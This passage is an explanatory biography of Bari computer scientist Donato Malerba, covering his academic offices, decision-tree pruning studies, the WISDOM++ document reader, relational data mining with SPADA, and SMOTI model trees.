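# Donato Malerba: career and research of a University of Bari computer scientist

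## Career at the University of Bari and offices held

Donato Malerba is an Italian computer scientist and full professor at the University of Bari Aldo Moro, a large public university in south-east Italy. He has worked on machine learning and data mining since the late 1980s. People outside those fields are most likely to know of him through FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), a research partnership that Italy funds from its national recovery plan. He is scientific head of the part of FAIR that works on "symbiotic" AI. He also ran Bari's Department of Computer Science from 2015 to 2022 and, for most of the same years, a national laboratory on big data.

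A bakery can illustrate the basic terms of his field. Suppose a baker has kept every till receipt for ten years and concludes, after a few wet Mondays, that rain cuts Monday sales. Drawing a general rule from particular examples in this way is inductive learning. Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task by finding regularities in data, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's bread sales better with each extra year of receipts. In data mining, a program searches all the receipts for useful patterns that nobody knew about, such as that people who buy rye bread tend to buy honey cake too, and the baker need not have a forecast in mind. Strictly speaking, data mining is only the pattern-finding step of knowledge discovery, a longer process that also includes cleaning up the receipts beforehand and judging afterwards whether the pattern means anything.

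Machine learning and data mining overlap considerably. In a survey of Italian research, Nicola Di Mauro, also of the University of Bari, wrote that the aim of machine learning is to find accurate models, while the aim of data mining is to find models that a person can interpret. The division is less clear in practice, since users may want a model that is both accurate and interpretable. Malerba has always worked in both fields.

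### Degree and academic ranks

Petrocelli and Ferilli (2023), in *L'informatica all'Università di Bari*, trace computing at Bari to a group of physicists who learned to use electronic computers in the 1960s to process data from high-energy experiments. The university opened a degree course in information sciences in 1970–71, the second in Italy after Pisa's. About fifty students enrolled in the first year, and by the mid-1980s there were about two thousand.

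Malerba graduated with honours in 1987 with a four-year *laurea* in computer science, according to the University of Bari's *Curriculum*, an undated page about him. The laurea was Italy's standard university degree until around 2000, when it was divided into a three-year and a two-year degree. It ended with a thesis and was close in level to a master's today. The entry doesn't include the university, but it was probably Bari, where he went on to work. The page lists no later doctorate, a degree Italy had created only in 1980. His thesis won him his first prize, one of the awards that IBM gave to the 25 best Italian master's theses in computer science, according to the university's *Attività di Ricerca*, a longer list of his activities last updated in June 2018.

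Italian academics of Malerba's generation had three permanent ranks: *ricercatore*, which English CVs translate as assistant professor, then associate professor and full professor, which official papers often call "second tier" and "first tier". Malerba became an assistant professor in 1991 and a full professor in 2006, but the date of his promotion to associate professor is unclear. The University of Bari lists him as assistant professor from 1991 to 2001 and as associate professor from 1998 to 2006. Nobody holds both ranks at once, so he was promoted in either 1998 or 2001, and one of the entries is off by three years. His other profiles do not settle which date is correct.

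Early in this period, Malerba worked mainly with his Bari colleagues Floriana Esposito and Giovanni Semeraro. From September to December 1992 he was an assistant specialist, a junior research title, in computer science at the University of California, Irvine, the only post abroad in his CV.

He still holds the full professorship. After a meeting of the department's council on 3 December 2025, the University of Bari appointed him to the panel choosing a new full professor in information processing systems, his own subject, and listed his rank as first tier.

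### Deputy director and director of the department

Malerba was deputy director from November 2005 to October 2008 and again from November 2010 to November 2015, about eight years in total, before he became director of the department. The University of Bari's *Nomina Sostituto Direttore di Dipartimento* (2011), a rector's decree, authorised him to stand in for the director, Anna Maria Fanelli, only when she was away or unable to act, and for no more than three months at a time. In January 2014, Fanelli wrote to the rector that, because of a clerical error, the request to appoint Malerba for her next term, from 1 November 2012, had never been sent. The rector then appointed him in a second decree, the University of Bari's *Nomina Sostituto Direttore di Dipartimento* (2014), more than fifteen months after the intended start date.

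From 2010 to 2017 he also directed the university's PhD School in Computer Science, so for about two years he headed both the school and the department.

Malerba became director of the department in 2015. The department was formed from an older institute on 1 January 1992, and Petrocelli and Ferilli list four directors before him, including Esposito and Fanelli.

The director of an Italian university department is a professor elected by colleagues for a fixed term. For example, the University of Bari's notice of its mathematics department's election, *Elezioni del Direttore del Dipartimento di Matematica per il Quadriennio Accademico 2026-2030* (2026), went to the department's professors and researchers and to its staff and student representatives. The director also chairs the department's council. In Malerba's first term, the council of his department consisted of all the department's professors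 and researchers, six representatives of the technical and administrative staff, nine students and one doctoral student (University of Bari, *Costituzione Consiglio di Dipartimento*, 2015). He also chaired a smaller executive board, the *giunta*, with three full professors, three associate professors, three researchers, one member of staff and one student (University of Bari, 2017).

These bodies deal mostly with hiring, money and teaching. The agenda in the University of Bari's *Verbale del Consiglio del Dipartimento di Informatica del 21 dicembre 2023* (2023), from the time of Malerba's successor, is fairly typical. The council had to name the panels that would select three full professors, deal with a fixed-term research post, and ratify decrees that the director had already issued. Directors issue such decrees alone, often on small matters. In the University of Bari's *Decreto Approvazione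 atti relativo al bando progetto PNC DARE* (2026), for example, the director approved the outcome of a selection for a two-month freelance contract. A director can therefore settle routine business alone, but needs the council's vote for decisions that affect the department for decades, above all who becomes a professor.

Malerba was director of the Department of Informatics from 2015 to 2022, according to his biographical note in a conference paper, Malerba (2025), in *Ripensare l'intelligenza artificiale*. The university's CV page also gives 2015 as the start date but still lists him in the post. The 2022 end date is consistent with the University of Bari's *Elezione del Direttore del Dipartimento di Informatica* (2022), which lists Filippo Lanubile as the only candidate for the 2022–2026 term. Malerba's seven years fit one term of three years and one of four. He was later one of three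 full professors standing for the department's executive board, according to the University of Bari's *Elenco candidati* (2022), which Lanubile signed as director that December.

In its plan for 2024–26, the University of Bari lists three bachelor's and three master's courses in the department he handed over, across two sites, Bari and Taranto.

### The KDDE research group

Within the department Malerba leads a research group called Knowledge Discovery and Data Engineering, or KDDE, which belongs to a larger laboratory, LACAM. In June 2018 the group had eleven people: one full professor, two associate professors, three assistant professors, one assistant researcher and four doctoral students. That count is certainly out of date. Michelangelo Ceci, who with Annalisa Appice is one of Malerba's main co-authors in later years, is now a full professor as well in SMASH's *University of Bari Aldo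 Moro*. (SMASH is a training programme for postdoctoral researchers, which the University of Nova Gorica in Slovenia runs; Malerba, Ceci and their colleague Gianvito Pio are among its supervisors.)

The KDDE group's *Research Topics* include data spread across several linked tables and data streams, which a program has to analyse as they arrive. They also include anomaly detection, the search for cases that do not fit the usual pattern, and "positive-unlabeled" learning, where a program has some confirmed examples of what it is looking for but none of anything else. The group applies its research to reading scanned documents, interpreting maps, reconstructing gene networks, predicting energy in smart grids, and cybersecurity. In its news, KDDE reported that staff training for a project called Kometa had begun at Acquedotto Pugliese, the regional water company. It also reported joining IMPETUS,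 a European research project that began in September 2020.

Malerba still publishes with the group. His entry in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, listed 92 journal articles by 2025, not counting conference papers, which often matter as much in the field.

### Offices in Italy and Europe

Malerba's first office outside the university was on the steering board of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AI*IA), where he served from 2001 to 2005. AI*IA is the learned society of Italian AI researchers and holds their yearly conference. Around the same time, he helped manage two EU-funded networks of research groups in knowledge discovery, KDNet (2002–2004) and KDUbiq (2005–2008). From 2013 to 2015, he was on the steering committee of the International Association for Statistical Computing.

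His longest connection is with CINI, the consortium through which Italy's public universities pool their research in computer science. Malerba sat on its steering committee from 2010 to 2015. CINI's press release *Consorzio Interuniversitario Nazionale per l'informatica* (2021) lists 49 member universities and more than 1,300 academics, and CINI (2024) lists 52 universities and more than 1,800 academics and researchers. Much of CINI's work happens in "national laboratories", which are networks of research units at member universities without a central facility. Each laboratory focuses on one theme, and its members bid for projects together, work with companies and advise public bodies.

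Malerba directed CINI's national big data laboratory from 2014 to 2021. *Il Laboratorio Nazionale Big Data*, a CINI leaflet from about 2020, lists him as director and puts the laboratory's size at 38 units and more than 300 academics. Italy had no organisation that brought data researchers together, so CINI wanted the laboratory to build a community of them and connect their work with national and regional innovation policies. Its members also helped to write proposals for European, national and regional funding. A director in this position mostly coordinates and speaks for the field rather than doing research in the ordinary sense.

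SMASH's *Donato Malerba* dates this post from 2023 to 2021, which is backwards. The end year is reliable, because CINI appointed Claudio Ardagna of the University of Milan to head the laboratory in July 2021. The start year, 2014, comes from Malerba's own note and fits with a workshop that CINI announced for the laboratory in December 2014, with Malerba as an organiser. "2023" could be a slip for 2013, but the two accounts would still differ by a year. The SMASH profile also lists him as "currently" deputy director. It is undated, but it includes his FAIR post, so it cannot be older than that. If that still holds, he is now deputy to Ardagna, whom CINI reappointed in 2024 for another three years. The laboratory has since changed its name from Big Data to Data Science.

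In 2015 and 2016 Malerba was on the board of directors of the Big Data Value Association, a European group of companies and research organisations that work with data. He also sat on the board of the association's public-private partnership with the EU, through which the two sides agreed on priorities for publicly funded research on big data. The University of Bari's 2018 list gives each post two sets of dates, 2015–2016 and 2005–2016, but the second must be a typing error, since the association did not exist before 2014.

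A profile from Fondazione Emblema, an Italian foundation, describes Malerba in the present tense as director of the department, director of the CINI laboratory and board member of the Big Data Value Association. He held all three positions at once only in 2015 and 2016, so the profile and its figure of more than 200 papers are about ten years old.

### Conferences and awards

Computer scientists publish a large part of their work at conferences, so those who chair them have real influence. Programme chairs organise the reviewing and decide which papers get in; a general chair is responsible for the whole event. The University of Bari lists these for Malerba:

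| Year | Event | Place | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | IEA-AIE, on industrial and engineering uses of AI | Bari | Programme co-chair |
| 2006 | CILC, the Italian conference on computational logic | Bari | Programme co-chair |
| 2006 | ISMIS, on methods for intelligent systems | Bari | Programme co-chair |
| 2007 | The Italian conference on database systems | Torre Canne di Fasano | Programme co-chair |
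| 2011 | ECML PKDD, on machine learning and knowledge discovery | Athens | Programme co-chair |
| 2016 | Algorithmic Learning Theory and Discovery Science, held jointly | Bari | General chair |
| 2017 | Winter School on Big Data | Bari | Co-chair |

All but one of these events took place in Bari or elsewhere in Apulia, so Malerba was often also the local host. The exception, ECML PKDD, is probably the most important in the field, as the main European conference on machine learning and data mining. He joined its steering board the year after the Athens conference and stayed until 2015. He has also served on the editorial boards of *Machine Learning* and *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, two of the leading journals, and has assessed research for funding agencies in Slovenia, Sweden, France, Flanders, Croatia and the Netherlands.

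His best-known award is the IBM Faculty Award of 2004, from a programme in which the company gave money to university researchers whose work interested it. Besides that and the 1987 thesis prize, he has won best-paper awards at a symposium on knowledge discovery in databases in 1996 and a conference on machine learning and data mining in 2012.

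## Early research: pruning decision trees and reading printed documents

Floriana Esposito was the more senior of Malerba's two main collaborators in the 1990s. She studied electronic physics at Bari, taught there from 1974, and first researched statistical methods for medical diagnosis before moving to machine learning. In 1989 she founded LACAM, the laboratory that Malerba's group belongs to. She became a full professor in 1994, then dean of computer science (1997–2002) and head of the department (2003–2008).

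The other collaborator was Giovanni Semeraro. He graduated from Bari in 1988, a year after Malerba, and both became assistant professors there in 1991. In his CV of May 2022, Semeraro lists a few months at Irvine in 1993, the year after Malerba's stay. He went on to work on recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or products that a person may like. In 2005 he founded the SWAP Research Group at Bari, which works on these systems and on software that processes human language. He won the IBM Faculty Award in 2015, eleven years after Malerba, and became a full professor in 2016.

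The three worked together on decision trees and on the automatic reading of printed documents. Their document reader used a decision tree to tell text from pictures.

### How a decision tree grows and why it needs pruning

A decision tree is a classifier that predicts the class of a case through a sequence of tests. The baker with ten years of till receipts could use one to predict whether a day will be busy or slow. The tree might first check whether it is raining and then, on rainy days, whether it is a Monday. Each path ends in a "leaf", which holds the prediction.

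A program grows the tree from past cases, starting at the top. It tries every available question on all the recorded days and picks the one that best separates busy days from slow ones. The answers divide the days into groups. The program repeats the search within each group, stopping when a group contains only busy days or only slow ones.

Each question splits the days into smaller groups, so the first question may be based on three thousand days and one near the bottom on only three. If the only three rainy Tuesdays with a street market happened to be busy, the tree will predict a busy day whenever those conditions return, even though the pattern may be a coincidence. A tree can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still predict badly, which is called overfitting. Pruning removes the branches that fit such coincidences.

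Many programs grow a full decision tree first and prune it afterwards, because stopping the growth early can miss useful questions. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1997) gives an example with eight cases, each described by two numbers. A case is positive if both numbers have the same sign and negative if the signs differ. Any single question about one of the numbers leaves an even mix of positives and negatives on both sides, so a program that stops when no question helps would stop immediately. But asking whether the first number is negative, and then whether the second is, sorts all eight cases correctly.

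### Two pruning methods by hand

Reduced-error pruning is the simplest method. It comes from Ross Quinlan, who also wrote C4.5, the program the Bari team used to grow its trees. The user holds back some past cases while the tree grows, then uses them to test each branch from the bottom up. If a branch makes 5 errors on the held-back cases and a single leaf in its place would make 4, the program replaces the branch with the leaf. It does the same if both would make 5, since the smaller tree is then just as good.

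Next, the program moves up to the question above. The new leaf makes 4 errors and its neighbour makes, say, 3, for a total of 7. If a single leaf replacing both would make 9 errors, the program keeps the question.

Esposito and colleagues proved that, of all the trees that cutting can produce, this procedure finds the smallest of those with the fewest errors on the held-back cases. The errors of separate branches add up, so the best choice within each branch also gives the best tree overall. But the procedure ignores the training cases when it decides what to cut. A branch may describe a real but rare pattern that appears in twenty training cases and no held-back ones. The branch and the leaf that would replace it then both make zero errors on the held-back cases, so the program cuts the branch.

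Quinlan's pessimistic error pruning needs no held-back cases. It counts errors on the training cases and adds half an error for every leaf to penalize complexity. For example, a branch with six leaves that makes 2 errors on 50 training cases has a count of 2 + 3 = 5. Replacing it with a single leaf that makes 5 errors gives a count of 5.5. The method accepts the leaf if its count is less than one standard error above the branch's. The standard error here is √(5 × 45 / 50), or about 2.1, so the limit is 7.1 and the method cuts the branch. The Bari team objected that the half-error penalty has no theoretical justification and suits some problems better than others.

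### The 1997 comparison

The study compared these two methods with four others:

| Method | How it decides what to cut | Held-back cases? | Tendency found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-error | Compares errors of branch and leaf on held-back cases | Yes | Cuts too much |
| Pessimistic error | Adds half an error per leaf to the training errors | No | No clear tendency |
| Minimum error | Estimates the error rate on new cases from the mix of classes in each group | Yes, to choose a setting | Cuts too little |
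| Critical value | Cuts questions that scored below a threshold when the tree grew | Yes, to choose the threshold | Cuts too little |
| Cost-complexity | Builds a series of ever smaller trees and picks one | Optional | Cuts too much under the "1SE" rule |
| Error-based (used in C4.5) | Uses a high estimate of each leaf's error rate | No | Cuts too little |

The 1SE rule selects the smallest tree whose error rate is within one standard error of the lowest. The team ran cost-complexity pruning with and without this rule, and with and without held-back cases, so it tested nine versions of the six methods.

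The main dispute was whether it is worth holding back some cases for pruning. In a comparison published in 1989, John Mingers had concluded that methods with a separate pruning set did better. Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, in *A Further Study of Pruning Methods in Decision Tree Induction*, had already found no support for this in a preliminary study of eleven datasets. They thought the earlier experiments were unfair because the methods with a pruning set had received those cases on top of the training data, while the other methods had received only the training data.

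For the 1997 study they therefore gave every method the same data. They divided each dataset at random into 49% for growing, 21% for pruning and 30% for testing. Methods that needed held-back cases grew a tree on the 49% and pruned it with the 21%, while the others used the whole 70% to grow and prune. The team recorded the error rate on the test cases and the number of leaves. It repeated this 25 times for each of 15 datasets and nine versions of the methods, making 3,375 runs. For one artificial dataset, it generated new cases each time instead. The data came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at Irvine, and included records of heart disease, thyroid disease and hepatitis, and measurements of irises and glass.

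Holding back cases for pruning did not generally help. Trees grown on 70% of the data were mostly more accurate than trees grown on 49%, so the methods with a pruning set started at a disadvantage and did not clearly make up for it. On some datasets, such as hepatitis, the tree grown on fewer cases could be the better starting point. Pessimistic and error-based pruning performed about as well as cost-complexity pruning without the 1SE rule. These two methods also improved accuracy on exactly the same datasets, even though Quinlan had presented error-based pruning as far more pessimistic.

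Pruning seldom made a tree less accurate. The clearest exception was an artificial problem of recognising digits on a faulty display. Pruning helped most where one class was much more common than the rest. In the Swiss heart data, for instance, only 6.5% of the cases belonged to the smaller class. The unpruned tree had more than ten times as many leaves as the best pruned one, and it made more errors than a single leaf that always predicted the larger class.

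To judge whether a method pruned too much or too little, the team compared the size of its trees with those produced by running reduced-error pruning on the test cases themselves. This can't be done in practice because it requires knowing the answers, but the team proved that it gives the smallest and most accurate tree that pruning could have reached. A method whose trees were larger than this had pruned too little. Esposito and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is a bit unfair to error-based pruning, which can also replace a branch with one from below it. Because their 25 test sets overlapped, they took a statistically significant difference to hold for these datasets but not necessarily for new data.

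Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1999), in *The effects of pruning methods on the predictive accuracy of induced decision trees*, repeated the comparison on 14 datasets with cross-validation, where each case is in the test set exactly once. Most of the conclusions held, so they probably do not depend on how the team divided the data. The conclusions are about single trees, however, and the 1997 study used only one way of choosing the questions. For data in tables, people now mostly use random forests and boosted trees, which combine the predictions of many trees.

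### From a scanned page to XML

One of the 15 datasets, "Blocks", was Malerba's own. It consisted of measurements of rectangles from scanned pages and came from the team's work on document understanding, which means identifying each part of a page. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of letters into text, but it doesn't identify which words are the title and which are the author's name. Commercial OCR programs around 2000 also tended to lose pictures and mix up the reading order of two-column pages.

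Malerba, Esposito and Semeraro (1997), in *Processing paper documents with WISDOM*, presented a system that analysed a page, recognised what kind of document it was, labelled its parts and then read the text with OCR. Its successor, WISDOM++, could also turn the result into a web page. Altamura, Esposito and Malerba (2001), in *Transforming paper documents into XML format with WISDOM++*, describe the whole process. (Oronzo Altamura was a physicist by training who had joined the Bari machine learning group.)

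WISDOM++ first straightens the scanned page. It tries different angles on a sample of the page and looks for the one at which lines of text stand out most sharply from the white gaps between them. It then shrinks the image to a quarter of its resolution, which also removes specks of dirt.

The program finds the blocks by filling in short white gaps between black dots, so that letters merge into words and words into solid rectangles. The size of the gaps it fills depends on how closely the page is printed. A page usually yields fewer than a hundred blocks. A decision tree then sorts these into text, horizontal lines, vertical lines, pictures (such as photographs) and graphics (such as line drawings). The tree uses eleven measurements, including a block's height and the share of it that is black.

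The program then recovers the layout by grouping blocks into lines, lines into paragraphs and so on, until each region should correspond to one meaningful part of the page, such as the title or the abstract. It relies on general typesetting conventions, for example that neighbouring parts of a column are equally spaced and that similar parts have similar heights.

The labels come from learned rules. A user marks the title, author and other parts on a set of training pages, and the program looks for rules that fit these examples. Under one rule it learned for scientific articles, a region is a running head (the line at the top of a page with the journal's name) if its centre lies between rows 18 and 32 of the reduced image and it is above a second region that is itself above a third. The reduced image of an A4 page has about 875 rows, so the running head has to be very near the top.

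A decision tree of the kind in the pruning study could not express this rule directly, because it tests only the properties of one case at a time, and "above" is a relation between two regions. Rules written in logic can describe such relations, and learning them is called inductive logic programming. Malerba's later work on linked tables draws on the same idea.

Finally, the user chooses which parts to read with OCR, and the program writes an XML file. XML is a text format in which labels around each piece of text identify what it is, so a search program can look for a name only among the authors. WISDOM++ also produces a style sheet that makes the web page look like the printed original.

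### How well the system worked

Altamura and colleagues tested WISDOM++ on 112 single pages, most of them first pages of articles from two conferences and a journal. The decision tree learned from 9,429 blocks and classified about 97.5% of 3,176 new ones correctly. The team also tried a version that learns only from its mistakes, so that users can correct it as they work. This version was almost as accurate, but stored 277 examples instead of 9,429 and took up less than 1 megabyte instead of 24.

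Layout was harder, and the program made errors in 11.6% of the columns and 6.6% of the final regions. These error rates are somewhat low because the team corrected the output of each step before testing the next, whereas errors can build up in ordinary use. On one page, a misplaced section boundary led the program to merge the abstract with the body of the article, and the labelling rules could not correct the mistake. A user had to fix such pages by hand.

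The 2001 tests did not cover the labelling. Some figures come from a later European project on film history, in which the team applied WISDOM++ to censorship papers from German, Austrian and Czech archives. Esposito, Malerba and colleagues report in *Machine Learning methods for automatically processing historical documents* that accuracy for nine parts of the German censorship decisions ranged from 74% for the censor's signature to 100% for four parts, including the title. They had only ten documents of this type and called the results preliminary.

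The rules from this project also show a risk of learning from so few examples. The program learned to recognise Austrian censorship cards only by the size of the scanned image, 1,689 to 1,730 dots long and 2,417 to 2,483 wide. This rule fitted the 18 cards in the sample but would fail if somebody scanned the same cards with a wider margin.

Malerba continued this work into the 2000s. In *Machine Learning for Reading Order Detection in Document Image Understanding* (2008), he, Ceci and Berardi used pages that WISDOM++ had processed to learn the order in which a person would read their parts. Today, neural networks trained on many page images do most of this work, and many general-purpose AI models can read a page directly and output its contents in a structured form.

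### The datasets he gave away

Malerba also gave two datasets from this research to the UCI repository. The smaller one, *Document Understanding* (Malerba, 1993), consists of 30 one-page letters from Olivetti, the Italian maker of typewriters and computers, and reached the repository in October 1994. It comes with six ready-made trials, each with 20 letters for training and 10 for testing. According to its notes, the task is to learn rules for finding the sender, receiver, logo, reference number and date. This is harder because the parts depend on one another. The best clue to one part may be its position relative to another, which the program also has to find.

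Page Blocks, the dataset from the pruning study, followed in mid-1995. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Page Blocks Classification* (1995) lists 5,473 blocks from 54 documents, with ten numerical features for each block and the same five classes that WISDOM++ used later. In the notes for the dataset, Malerba (1995), in *Blocks Classification*, wrote that all the cases had been checked personally, so there should be few wrong labels. He gives these counts:

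| Class | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4,913 | 89.8% |
| Horizontal line | 329 | 6.0% |
| Picture | 115 | 2.1% |
| Vertical line | 88 | 1.6% |
| Graphic | 28 | 0.5% |

A program that labeled every block "text" would be right in 89.8% of cases but would never find a picture. High accuracy on data like this is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The same is probably true of WISDOM++'s 97.5%, since most blocks on a printed page are text. The imbalance also makes Page Blocks useful for testing whether a method can find rare classes.

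However, the labels for the two rarest kinds of image, pictures and graphics, may be swapped. The data file identifies classes only by number. Malerba's description gives pictures the number 3 and graphics the number 5, but his table of counts lists them in the opposite order, so the 28 blocks could be either. This doesn't affect a program's score, but it does affect how the score is interpreted.

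The Page Blocks dataset has outlasted the system it was made for. OpenML, a website where researchers share datasets and results, has a copy called *page-blocks* (2014) that is tagged for seven studies.

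## Later research: linked tables, maps and large language models

The rules that WISDOM++ learned for labelling scanned pages described the relative positions of regions on the page. Maps contain many similar relations, such as a road crossing a town or a town bordering the sea. After 2000, Malerba and Francesca Lisi, a department colleague who works on inductive logic programming, searched maps for patterns. He also led Bari's part of SPIN, an EU project on mining spatial data of public interest.

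His other main collaborators from this time on were Ceci and Appice, who worked with him and Esposito on model trees. Appice has since become his closest co-author. She co-wrote 26 of the 33 journal articles that dblp lists for Malerba from 2020 to 2025, and Ceci co-wrote five. He still publishes occasionally with Semeraro, as in a 2023 article on software that supports decisions about compliance with the EU's data protection law.

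### Why flattening linked tables causes trouble

Most data mining programs expect a single table with one row per case. A map database instead has one table of towns, another of roads, another of rivers, and further tables that record which road or river crosses which town. Here is a small invented map:

| Town | Roads that cross it | Rivers that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Motorway, main road | Lim, Oss |
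| B | Motorway | Lim |
| C | Motorway | None |
| D | Main road | Oss |
| E | Motorway | Oss |

An association rule is a statement that cases with one feature tend to have another, such as "if a motorway crosses a town, a river crosses it too". Its support is the share of all cases that have both features. Three of the five towns (A, B and E) have both a motorway and a river, so the support is 60%. Its confidence is the share of cases with the first feature that also have the second. Four towns have a motorway and three of those have a river, so the confidence is 75%.

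If an analyst flattens the map into one table with a row for every combination of town, road and river, the program counts rows instead of towns and gets both the support and the confidence wrong. Town A has two roads and two rivers, so it takes up four rows, and the table has eight rows for five towns. Four of the eight rows contain a motorway and a river, so the program calculates the support as 50%. Five rows contain a motorway, so it calculates the confidence as 80%.

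The analyst could keep one row per town and store only totals, such as "two roads, two rivers". The counts would then be right, but the table would no longer show which roads they were, or that the same motorway also runs through town B. Relational data mining avoids both the wrong counts and the lost detail by leaving the tables as they are and counting towns.

But a rule can have high confidence and still be uninformative. Rivers cross four of the five invented towns (80%), so a town with a motorway is slightly less likely than average to have a river.

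### Searching at several levels of detail

*Inducing Multi-Level Association Rules from Multiple Relations* (Lisi and Malerba, 2004) is about finding rules that can be general or specific. A rule might cover all roads or only motorways, for example, or all milk or only low-fat milk. Specific rules tend to be more useful, since a shop learns more from "people who buy low-fat milk buy wheat bread" than from "people who buy milk buy bread". But specific combinations are rarer. Few people buy a jacket together with hiking boots, though many may buy some kind of outerwear with them, and a program that considers only individual products would miss that pattern.

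Their program, SPADA, starts at the most general level. For a map of large towns, it might first count the towns that a road crosses, then those that also border water. It adds one condition at a time and drops any pattern whose support falls below a minimum set by the user. At the next level, it makes the surviving patterns more specific, replacing "road" with "motorway" or "water" with "sea". If too few towns both border water and are crossed by a road, SPADA does not test the motorway version. The user can set a different minimum for each level, so that specific patterns need not be as common as general ones.

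SPADA also records which towns fitted each pattern. When it adds a condition to a pattern, it checks only those towns, since a town that doesn't fit the shorter pattern can't fit the longer one. Finally, it turns the remaining patterns into rules and keeps those with enough confidence.

One example in the paper is the rule that if a motorway crosses a large town, the town borders the sea, which has 36.36% support and 66.7% confidence. These percentages fit a map of eleven large towns, where six are on a motorway and four of those six are on the coast.

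An earlier program, WARMR, could find patterns across linked tables, but according to Lisi and Malerba, it did not properly handle categories within categories. For example, it could produce a pattern about a town crossed by something that is both a road and a motorway, without detecting that the road condition was redundant.

### The Stockport studies

Lisi and Malerba tried SPADA on digital maps and 1991 census data for Stockport, a district of Greater Manchester, England. The census divided Stockport into 589 small areas, grouped into 22 wards.

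They first looked at commuting around the M63 motorway. In one rule, if an area on the motorway is close to South Reddish, the motorway also links it to an area in Cheadle where 52–54% of residents aged 16 and over drive to work outside the district. The rule has 60% support and 100% confidence. SPADA found it only at the more detailed level, where rules could include individual wards.

The supports in the published examples are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that only about ten areas lay on the motorway. If so, the 100% figure is based on only six areas, all of which fit the rule. SPADA produced 1,862 rules from this small set, far more than a planner could read. Lisi and Malerba listed better measures of a rule's interest as future work.

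The new version of SPADA was more efficient. At the detailed level, it considered 923 candidate patterns, compared with 14,774 in an earlier run on the same data, and found the same number of frequent patterns, 651. The whole search took about 25 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time.

The other study examined access to Stepping Hill, the site of a large hospital in Stockport. The maps recorded which roads, railways and bus lines touched each area, but not whether a person could get from one area to another. Lisi and Malerba therefore wrote logical definitions, for example that a road connects two areas if it crosses both. SPADA could then use "can reach by public transport" as if it were recorded in the database.

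Here the program found 944 rules. Under one of them, if people in an area can reach the hospital only by road, between 23% and 65% of households have no car. This held for 58 areas, with a confidence of 56%. The matching rule for areas with public transport held for 33, with a confidence of 61%. A planner would care most about the 58 areas, where many people have neither a car nor another way to get to the hospital. But the two confidences are close, so the rules are not a sign that areas without public transport have unusually few cars.

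Lisi and Malerba acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The census was out of date, and a railway line through an area does not mean that trains stop there. The Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, had drawn its digital maps for printing, so a road that passed under a bridge could look blocked. Lisi and Malerba still planned to ask experts in the field to evaluate the results, so the studies show what SPADA can find without establishing that it helped anyone plan bus routes.

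### Model trees with two kinds of node

In 2004 Malerba, Esposito, Ceci and Appice also published *Top-down induction of model trees with regression and splitting nodes*, which presents a method for building model trees to predict numbers. A model tree applies a series of tests to a case, as a decision tree does, but each leaf holds a linear equation instead of a class. A baker could use one to predict how many cakes will sell on a given day.

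The usual approach is to divide the cases first, then fit an equation in each leaf. This works badly for an effect that applies to every case. If more market stalls always mean more customers, the program has to estimate that effect separately in each leaf, using only the cases there, and readers of the tree can't easily tell that it is the same effect.

The Bari method, SMOTI (Stepwise Model Tree Induction), builds trees with two kinds of node. A splitting node tests a condition and sends cases down different branches depending on the result. A regression node fits a straight line to one variable, subtracts what the line explains, and passes all its cases down a single branch.

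Take four invented market days on which both stalls and coach parties bring customers:

| Day | Stalls | Coaches | Honey cakes sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 31 |

Sales here are exactly 10 cakes, plus 2 for each stall and 3 for each coach. SMOTI has to find this rule one variable at a time.

A regression node on stalls gives the line *cakes = 13 + 5 × stalls*. The slope is too steep because larger markets also attract more coaches, so it includes sales to customers who came by coach. SMOTI subtracts the line's predictions from the sales, which leaves −3, +3, −3 and +3.

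SMOTI then removes the effect of stalls from the number of coaches as well. The best line for that is *coaches = 1 + stalls*, and the remainders are −1, +1, −1 and +1. A line through the two sets of remainders has a slope of 3, the true effect of a coach. If SMOTI had used the original coach numbers, the slope would have been 1.5.

Adding the pieces together gives the right equation:

*cakes = 13 + 5 × stalls + 3 × (coaches − 1 − stalls) = 10 + 2 × stalls + 3 × coaches*

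Suppose that, after the regression on stalls, the tree splits the days into rainy and dry. Each branch fits its own line for coaches, but both keep the line for stalls, which SMOTI estimated from all the days together. A regression near the root therefore affects every leaf below it, while one in a leaf affects only that leaf. The number in front of "stalls" can still differ between the final equations, because each equation also includes its own correction for coaches.

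At each step, SMOTI chooses between a split and a regression. Comparing their errors directly would favor the split, because a split allows a separate line on each side and a regression fits only one. SMOTI therefore scores a regression by the error that would remain after the best split below it.

The team compared SMOTI with two other programs for growing model trees, M5′ and RETIS. SMOTI was more accurate than both on artificial data. On standard benchmark datasets it beat RETIS, but its difference from M5′ was not statistically significant. The benchmarks are probably the better guide, since researchers who make their own data can build in the structure their method is designed to find. The stronger argument for SMOTI is that its trees were generally simple and showed which effects were shared.

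Like decision trees, these trees can grow too large. In *Simplifying Model Trees with Regression and Splitting Nodes*, Ceci, Appice and Malerba (2002) had already adapted reduced-error pruning to an earlier version of the method. They also tried "grafting", which replaces a branch with a smaller one from below it. The simplified trees did better in most of the tests.

### From readable trees to neural networks

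Around 2018 Malerba's group began to publish regularly on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In 2019 he, Appice, Giovanna Castellano and Vincenzo Pasquadibisceglie used a type of network best known for recognising images to predict how a business process would continue. In this task, called predictive process monitoring, a program uses the steps taken so far, say in handling an insurance claim, to forecast the next step or the outcome.

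Much of the group's recent work is in explainable AI, methods that show people why a model gave a particular output. Such methods are needed because people can read a small model tree but not the millions of numbers inside a neural network. FOX (2021) and PROPHET (2024) predict and explain business processes, and TSUNAMI (2024) predicts and explains which customers are about to leave a retailer. SILVIA (2023) maps bark beetle damage to forests in images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. GANDALF (2025) does the same task by turning the images into written "stories" for a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text.

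### Predicting hospital admissions from patients' stories

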